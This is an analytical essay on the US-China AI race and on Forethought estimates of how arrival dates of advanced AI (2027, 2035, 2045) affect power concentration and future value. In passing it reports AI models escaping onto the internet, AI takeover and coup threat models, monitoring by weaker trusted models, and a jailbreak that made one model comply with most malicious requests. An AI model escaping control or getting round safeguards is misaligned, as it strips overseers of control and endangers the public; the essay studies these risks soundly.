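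In October 2023 President Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It calls for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system, and for AI to remain under human control. It opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It also opposes forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI, a clear reference to export controls. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai, and promised to share AI with developing countries.

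These aims would suit a country that is behind, and China might drop some of them if it led. They also protect each government's right to control AI at home, including through censorship. Still, the declared aims are closer to a world order that leaves governments alone than to one that exports Chinese rule.

China's domestic AI plans are mostly economic. In 2017 the government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer reports that the government's more recent AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The plans don't describe a bid for permanent world power, but Chinese leaders could change their aims once they see what AI can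 do.

### Who gains from each answer

Several of those who say America must win would profit from policies based on that belief. After publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on President Trump's AI plan, including to argue for looser copyright rules. The Decoder reports that critics of Anthropic point to its $200 million Pentagon contract as well as its stake in export controls.

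Transformer, which is sceptical of the race, says that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The Chinese government benefits if foreigners think a Chinese lead in AI would be harmless. These interests don't show who is right, and the forum writers on both sides, whose stakes are less obvious, disagree just as much.

### A small group could seize power inside the leading country

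A democracy that leads in AI might not stay a democracy, though the comparison so far has assumed it would. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overthrows the political and military authorities. The plotters might be a head of government, a group of officials or the executives of a company. They would need far fewer allies than past plotters, because AI could do the work of soldiers, analysts and administrators who might otherwise refuse to take part.

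A takeover might be hard to recognize as a coup at first. In the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it for political strategy and propaganda, and to find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Each step might be legal, or at least arguably so. Courts and voters might have little power left by the time they understood what had happened.

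Amodei, who wants democracies to lead, shares the worry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained humans would be more likely to refuse. AI could also infer intimate details of every citizen's life from already available information, a capability that current civil liberties law doesn't anticipate. He wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders.

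The enforcer argument, that AI makes tyranny easier, therefore applies to both countries. American courts, elections and newspapers would make a seizure of power harder if they had time to react. China has fewer such obstacles, but power there is already so concentrated that a seizure would change less. A single American ruler with no party to answer to might be more dangerous than a collective leadership. MacAskill thinks people who become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, though China's system could produce such a ruler too.

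A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that human plotters would make an AI takeover easier, because they would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't use many humans to watch it. An attempted coup in the leading country could therefore end with no human in charge, not even the plotters.

### Would a company's values survive state control?

The leading companies have different owners and have made different promises. Anthropic created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint the board of the new for-profit company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund.

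The leaders' stated politics differ less than one might expect. Sam Altman of OpenAI has long supported a universal basic income, and Amodei suggests that taxes on AI companies or capital gains could pay for one. A participant in the forum debate finds these views encouraging and sees nothing comparable from Chinese laboratories. But it is easy to promise to share wealth that doesn't exist yet. A board's formal control can also fail when it matters. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but staff and investors objected, and he was back within five days.

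A company's values would probably not last long against a determined government. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June showed how quickly officials can act, and a government that took over a company could replace its managers and retrain its models. Anthropic points out that anyone who has an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. A government with a company's private model files could do the same.

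The company's choices could still matter in two ways. If it automated AI research before the government understood the situation, its own rules might apply for some months. Engineers who opposed a change could also refuse to help with it, although automated researchers would reduce their influence. If advanced AI arrives in 2027, the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore matter for a while. If it arrives in 2035, when officials will have had years to prepare, the form of state control seems more important than which company built the system.

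### The arrival date also decides who is in office

In the United States or China, a handful of people would make the main decisions, and the arrival date affects who they are. People often overlook this when they speak of either country as a single decision-maker with fixed aims.

| AI arrives at the end of | US president | Presidential elections before then | Xi Jinping's age |
|---|---|---|---|
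| 2027 | Donald Trump, if he completes his term | 0 | 74 |
| 2030 | The winner of the 2028 election | 1 | 77 |
| 2035 | The winner of the 2032 election | 2 | 82 |
| 2045 | The winner of the 2044 election | 5 | 92 |

The next US presidential term begins on 20 January 2029. If advanced AI arrives in early 2027, voters would have to wait nearly two years to choose a new president, and an intelligence explosion might be over by then. If it arrives in late 2028, it would come during an election or a handover, when a government is least able to make difficult decisions and a departing president is most tempted to stay.

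China's government in 2045 could differ more from today's than today's does from some democracies, for better or worse. China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and Xi Jinping has no obvious successor ahead of the Communist Party's next congress in 2027. Mao Zedong ruled until he died at 82, the age Xi would reach in 2035. Within about two years of Mao's death, China had begun the market reforms that transformed its economy. The Soviet Union also changed course sharply after Stalin died and again under Mikhail Gorbachev.

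If life-extending technology arrives soon after advanced AI, the leaders then in office might never have to step down because of old age. A 74-year-old leader in 2027 would then matter far more than any leader of that age has before. This makes individual leaders a bigger concern in China, where one person has more power and no election is due. It also gives an American president a new motive to ignore term limits.

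### Why the leader's identity might not matter

Different leaders might end up making similar choices. If superintelligent advisers helped people reason carefully about ethics, Americans and Chinese might gradually come to agree. Forethought's *Better Futures* argues against relying on this, because people would have to converge on the right views and also want to act on them. A ruler might never ask the advisers, or might choose to become so certain of a favourite doctrine that no evidence could change their mind.

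Trade between value systems needs less agreement. Suppose one group cares mostly about life on Earth and another wants to fill distant galaxies with happy minds. Each could get nearly everything it wants by giving up resources it hardly values. It would then matter less which group was strongest, as long as the others had something to bargain with. But the book also discusses how a group could gain by threatening to do what others most fear. And MacAskill notes that a dictatorship would lose most of the benefit of trade, because it would have nobody to trade with.

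Ordinary people's values may not differ enormously between China and the United States. In the comments on *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, researchers describe a survey of more than 1,000 people in which about 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of Americans consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment for some people. The difference between the countries is uncertain because the researchers had to discard nearly two-thirds of the original answers. The more worrying result is that a sizeable minority in both countries held this view.

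Later shocks could also undo what the first leader did. New technologies, wars and succession crises have ended every earlier attempt at permanent rule. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson agrees with most of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* but disagrees with it about value lock-in. MacAskill replies to the historical objection by comparing civilisation to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a long time and then settles in one slot. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but it isn't evidence that change will end soon.

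Finally, AI might escape human control and serve no country. MacAskill thinks it is inconsistent to conclude, as some people do, that preventing this is the only thing that matters in the long run. AI systems that took over would probably build a civilisation of their own, so anyone who wants to prevent a takeover is already judging one kind of civilisation to be worse than another. If we can make that judgement about AI and humans, we can at least try to make it about the United States and China.

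As a rough calculation with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that AI takes over regardless of who leads, a 20% chance that a small group seizes power in the United States and governs no better than the CCP would, and a 50% chance that trade, convergence or later shocks erase the difference between the two countries. The leader's nationality would then matter 28% as much as it first seems to (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5).

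If a future under Chinese leadership were worth 80% as much as one under a democratic America, the expected difference would be 0.28 × 0.2, or about 0.06. A leader six percentage points less likely to lose control of its AI would offset that difference. So how carefully the leader handles safety could matter as much as its politics.

American companies probably have an advantage here at present. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But that test measures misuse by customers, not loss of control, and the models that escaped onto the internet in July were OpenAI's. Also, a party that puts staying in power above everything else has a strong reason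 to stop any AI it can't control.

### What evidence could settle the disagreement?

Some of these questions can be tested by experiment. One team could train a model to refuse unlawful orders, and another with full access to the model could try to remove the refusals. If the second team easily succeeded every time, a company's stated values would offer little protection against a government or a group of insiders. Developers could also publish who can secretly give instructions to their most capable models. Seizing power would be much harder if nobody could.

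Researchers could test whether views converge by asking people and AI models with very different starting positions to argue and reflect for a long time. Agreement between Chinese and American models would be weak evidence, because many Chinese models may have learned from American ones. Agreement between people with no reason to please each other would be more convincing.

Political events also provide evidence. Xinjiang, which has some of China's most advanced surveillance systems, so far seems to allow less criticism than it used to, which suggests that surveillance does not make rulers feel secure enough to relax. In the United States, the main tests are whether officials obey courts that limit their use of AI and whether power changes hands normally in January 2029. China's next succession will show whether the country's aims depend on the party or on Xi. If AI research is automated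 in 2027, both transitions will probably come too late to inform the most important decisions.

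## How do the estimates change between 2027, 2035 and 2045?

In Forethought's January 2026 note, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill give separate numerical estimates of who would gain a decisive advantage, and how good the future is likely to be afterwards, for arrival dates at the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Both expected the future to be best if AI automates its own research around 2035, provided that humanity avoids an AI takeover.

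The estimates were meant to show in which scenario work on AI risks does the most good, not to recommend an arrival date. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better.

### The three scenarios

In the 2027 scenario, the world looks much as it does today. Few governments, and few industries apart from software, make much use of AI. No binding international agreement covers it, and the US government has no major programme of safety research.

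By 2035, people have had a decade to get used to AI as capable as that of early 2026. Progress may have been steady but slow, or today's methods may have reached their limits and caused a short slump. AI's side effects by then include faster science, more propaganda and a greater danger of engineered diseases. By 2045, AI is deeply integrated into the economy, and people may be able to use many AI workers of roughly human ability to manage the intelligence explosion.

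*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) gives a similar picture of 2035. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks a burst bubble may have removed today's leading companies by then, and that export controls may have backfired after giving China 13 years to build its own chip industry. According to Ord, the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

### Who gains a decisive advantage?

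Taylor gives China a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of a decisive strategic advantage in 2027, 2035 and 2045, and the United States 85%, 55% and 35%. MacAskill estimates the chance that any country gets such an advantage, which falls from 90% to 75% to 60%, and the chance that the United States beats China to AGI, which falls from 95% to 80% to 50%. Multiplying his two sets of numbers makes them comparable with Taylor's, assuming that only the winner of that race could gain the advantage.

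| Decisive advantage goes to | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Taylor | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| United States, MacAskill | 86% | 60% | 30% |
| China, Taylor | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| China, MacAskill | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Nobody, Taylor | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Nobody, MacAskill | 10% | 25% | 40% |

Taylor and MacAskill agree closely about the United States but differ about what happens if it doesn't dominate. Taylor expects China to dominate in most of those cases, while MacAskill thinks it more likely, at least in 2027 and 2035, that no country will.

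These chances feed into the first of four factors, the probability of avoiding extreme concentration of power over roughly the next century. Forethought defines extreme concentration as fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all of the world's resources. Taylor puts the risk at about 50% if China dominates. If the United States dominates, her estimate of the risk of a coup falls from 22% for 2027 to 10% for 2035 and 7% for 2045, because a slower takeoff gives people more time to prevent one. For 2027, the total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%.

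| Taylor's risk of extreme concentration | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through Chinese dominance | 5.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Through American dominance | 18.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Total | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |
| Chance of avoiding it, rebuilt | 76.3% | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| Chance of avoiding it, published | 76% | 80% | 75% |

The total risk changes little, but its main source shifts from American to Chinese dominance. American dominance accounts for about four-fifths of the risk if advanced AI arrives in 2027, and Chinese dominance for about nine-tenths if it arrives in 2045. The published figure for 2045 is 2.5 percentage points higher than Taylor's inputs imply.

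MacAskill gives the same 50% risk for China and a range of 10–20% for the United States, depending on the year. His published results of 80.1% for 2027, 86.5% for 2035 and 80.1% for 2045 imply American risks of about 21%, 10% and 16%. It's unclear why the American risk would rise again after 2035. If it stayed at 10%, his 2045 result would be 82%.

### Multiplying the four factors

Taylor and MacAskill measure value on a scale from 0 (AI takes over) to 1 (the best future humanity could achieve). They assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best, and that any one of four failures would almost certainly prevent such a future.

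Besides concentrated power, the failures are a catastrophe such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic, too few people with good enough values, and a failure of reflection or trade. For example, people with good values might settle on their views too early or abandon them because of false ideas spread by AI. Groups with different values might fail to reach deals that suit them all. Each probability in the table assumes that humanity has avoided an AI takeover and the failures listed above it.

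| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Successful reflection and trade | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
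| Product, recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.0436 | 0.0681 | 0.0420 |
| Product, published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

MacAskill and Taylor both estimate that the future is most valuable if advanced AI arrives in 2035. Their published values for 2045 don't equal the product of their factors, and rounding can't explain the differences. MacAskill's factors multiply to 0.042, not 0.043, which hardly matters. Taylor's multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, so correcting her value lowers her ratio between 2035 and 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75. After both authors' products are recalculated, 2035 is 31–56% better than 2027 and 62–75% better than 2045. Taylor's order is unchanged, with 2045 last, and MacAskill's estimates for 2027 and 2045 are almost equal.

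Taylor's results are about four to five times as high as MacAskill's, mostly because the two disagree about values. MacAskill gives some weight to the view that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism have values good enough to lead to a near-best future. Few people meet that standard, and he thinks one of them is especially unlikely to be in power if China dominates.

The estimates explicitly include the chances of Chinese and American dominance only in the first factor, concentration of power, which explains little of the fall in value from 2035 to 2045. If we divide up the fall using logarithms, this factor accounts for 12% of it in Taylor's estimates and 16% in MacAskill's. Reflection and trade account for more than half of the fall in Taylor's estimates, and values account for nearly three-quarters of it in MacAskill's. Forethought names the influence of authoritarian governments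 as the main reason for the lower value in 2045, but that influence enters the estimates mostly through judgements not calculated from a formula, and Taylor calls her numbers for three of the four factors "illegible guesses".

### Which assumptions change the ranking?

A first test lowers the risk of extreme concentration under Chinese dominance from 50% to 20%, roughly the American risk in 2027. One reason to try a lower number is that some people doubt a Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one. *China won't win the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, expresses this doubt.

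A second test changes when China overtakes the United States in chips, which seemed most plausible in the late 2030s, if it happens at all. Forethought doesn't use a crossover year, so the test uses China's 2045 chances of dominance for 2035, as if China had caught up by the early 2030s. The reverse test uses China's 2035 chances for 2045, as if it hadn't caught up by 2045.

The table gives the value of the future as a percentage of the best possible value. It uses the rebuilt first factor for Taylor and the American coup risks that MacAskill's results imply.

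| Test | Taylor 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 21.1 | 27.3 | 15.2 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| 20% concentration risk under China | 21.9 | 30.4 | 18.3 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| Early crossover, affecting only concentration | 21.1 | 24.5 | 15.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Early crossover, also affecting values and reflection | 21.1 | 15.1 | 15.2 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
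| Late crossover, affecting only concentration | 21.1 | 27.3 | 17.0 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 4.5 |

With the lower concentration risk, 2035 still ranks first in both sets of estimates. In MacAskill's, 2045 moves ahead of 2027, as it would if the risk under Chinese dominance were anywhere below about 39%. But someone who thinks Chinese leaders are less dangerous would probably also raise the later estimates of values and reflection. If those estimates were the same for 2045 as for 2035, the two dates would be almost tied, at 29.7 and 30.4 for Taylor and 6.9 and 7.2 for MacAskill.

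An early crossover makes 2027 the best date only if it also worsens values and reflection in 2035. Those two factors would have to move just over a third of the way towards their 2045 levels in Taylor's estimates, and almost nine-tenths of the way in MacAskill's. A late crossover has a smaller effect, but it still puts 2045 slightly ahead of 2027 in MacAskill's estimates.

The assumption that only near-best futures matter makes all the gaps look large. If every future without an AI takeover were instead worth at least half as much as the best one, 2035 would be only 5% better than 2027 and 10% better than 2045 on Taylor's estimates, and between 2% and 3% better than either on MacAskill's. That assumption is too generous, since some of these futures include extinction. But a reader who thinks a merely decent future is worth a lot has much less reason to care about the ranking.

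Taylor and MacAskill initially thought that later dates would probably be better, because an early intelligence explosion seemed so chaotic and they hadn't fully appreciated how much more likely a Chinese advantage became at later dates. They now warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise "on a different day", could easily put 2027 first. Small changes to probabilities that nobody knows how to measure would be enough. Taylor would only have to raise her 2027 estimates for values and for reflection by eight percentage points each, while MacAskill would have to raise one of his by 3.5 points and the other by 10.

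### Adding the chance of an AI takeover

The calculation covers only futures in which humanity keeps control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls any analysis that ignores loss of control "drastically incomplete". Forethought discusses this risk at length elsewhere in its note, but doesn't quantify it for each date.

Taylor and MacAskill think AI takeover is probably less likely if advanced AI arrives later, partly because takeoff would probably be slower. A slower takeoff helps because the most practical safeguards use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, which works badly if capabilities jump. But a later arrival could also add risk, because today's methods may be unusually safe. Current models learn from human writing and so understand human values well, while a later method might train AI from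 scratch to succeed at some task.

To account for takeover, we can multiply each date's value by the chance of avoiding takeover. If the risk falls over time, this raises the value of later dates relative to earlier ones. With Taylor's corrected products, 2045 would have a higher value than 2027 if the takeover risk fell from 50% for a 2027 arrival to below 33% for a 2045 arrival. With MacAskill's, a fall from 50% to 48% would be enough.

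The starting risk matters too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of when countries would choose to pause, assumes a 15% chance of a catastrophe such as a permanent loss of human control. It bases this loosely on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of such disasters. If the risk in 2027 were only 15%, Taylor's estimate for 2045 would stay below the one for 2027 even if the risk fell to zero by 2045. 2045 could be the best of the three dates only if the takeover risk in 2035 were above about 43% in Taylor's estimates, or 38% in MacAskill's, and then fell steeply.

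Rendall and colleagues also worry about war, which the calculation does include under "other catastrophes". A race could frighten a rival into attacking, and they argue it could also push weaker nuclear powers to automate their launch decisions. Taylor suggests that a very fast takeoff might instead leave a rival no time to consider war. The disagreement barely affects the ranking. 2027 would take first place from 2035 in Taylor's estimates only if the risk of these catastrophes in 2035 were about 27% instead of 4%.

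### People alive now

Taylor and MacAskill judge each date by its effect on the long-term future. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today and mostly favours earlier dates. About 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, roughly 500 million would die between 2027 and 2035, and 1.1 billion between 2027 and 2045. Superintelligent medicine might save many of them.

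In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it at once would be better for the average person than never launching it if the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

The same lifespans give a rough comparison of the three dates. Suppose that superintelligence comes soon after AI automates research, that each person has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year before superintelligence arrives, and that an arrival in 2027 has a 50% chance of killing everyone. Waiting until 2035 would lengthen the average life only if the risk fell below about 40%, and waiting until 2045 only if it fell below about 23%. Safety research might reduce the risk that much, but it would have to make enough progress to outweigh the deaths that occur during the delay.

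If safety improves over time, the best delay in Bostrom's model is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. In many versions of the model, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to study. Elderly, sick and very poor people have more reason to want an early date than the young and comfortable.

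Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, so the two calculations are about different moral questions. They also interact, because the gain in lifespan depends on ordinary people getting the medicine, and a group of 20 people who controlled the world's resources might not share it.

### How likely is each date?

Forethought compares the three dates without estimating how likely they are, so calculating an overall chance of Chinese dominance requires combining Taylor's numbers with a forecast of when AI will arrive. Ord splits Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by American presidential term, giving a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. If China's chance of a decisive advantage is 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% in those periods (the 20% is an interpolation), its overall chance is about 26%. Nearly half of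 that comes from arrivals after January 2037.

Kokotajlo has since moved towards earlier dates, which would lower China's overall chance. Ord's own forecast would raise it to a little over a third, because he gives a one-in-five chance that advanced AI arrives in the next five years and a median date of 2038. In July 2026, the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

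One reader of Ord's essay, who gave a 25% chance of automated AI research within two and a half years, thought most people should still concentrate on early dates, because early arrivals are riskier and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. People who replied to Forethought's forum post were more sympathetic to focusing on later dates, and one thought that people who work on AI risk neglect them.

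### Do other forecasters agree about who will lead?

The few comparable forecasts are close to the 2035 estimates. In late 2025, 17 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will China have the largest AI model in 2035?* (2024) put the chance at 25%. That lies between MacAskill's 20% chance of China winning the race on that date and Taylor's 30% chance of a Chinese decisive advantage. But the largest model may not be the best one, and 17 people are a small sample.

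In August 2025, 61 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) gave Google's parent company Alphabet a 35% chance, OpenAI 21% and Anthropic 18%, or 74% for the three together. The question covers every arrival date up to 2075, so the total should be lower than it would be for an arrival in 2027. The order already looks out of date, because Google has spent most of 2026 behind the other two.

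An older forum report, *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower*, expressed 70% confidence that the United States was "much more likely" than China to create transformative AI first, especially within 5 to 15 years. As one reader objected, this doesn't specify how likely an American lead is. Taylor's and MacAskill's numbers are guesses too, but other people can check and change them.

A survey of 362 foreign policy experts casts more doubt on the idea that any country will dominate. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. Taylor's estimates imply an 85% chance that the United States or China will have a decisive advantage if advanced AI arrives in 2035, and MacAskill's imply 75%.

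The experts weren't told to assume that AI would have automated its own research by then, so some may have imagined a world with no intelligence explosion. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. Only 39% of respondents rated themselves as familiar with technical developments in AI.

If the chance of anyone gaining a decisive advantage in 2035 were 46% instead of 85%, with the same split between the two countries, Taylor's value for that date would rise from 27.3 to 30.5. This would strengthen the case for 2035, unless having dozens of groups with frontier AI made engineered pandemics and other catastrophes much more likely.
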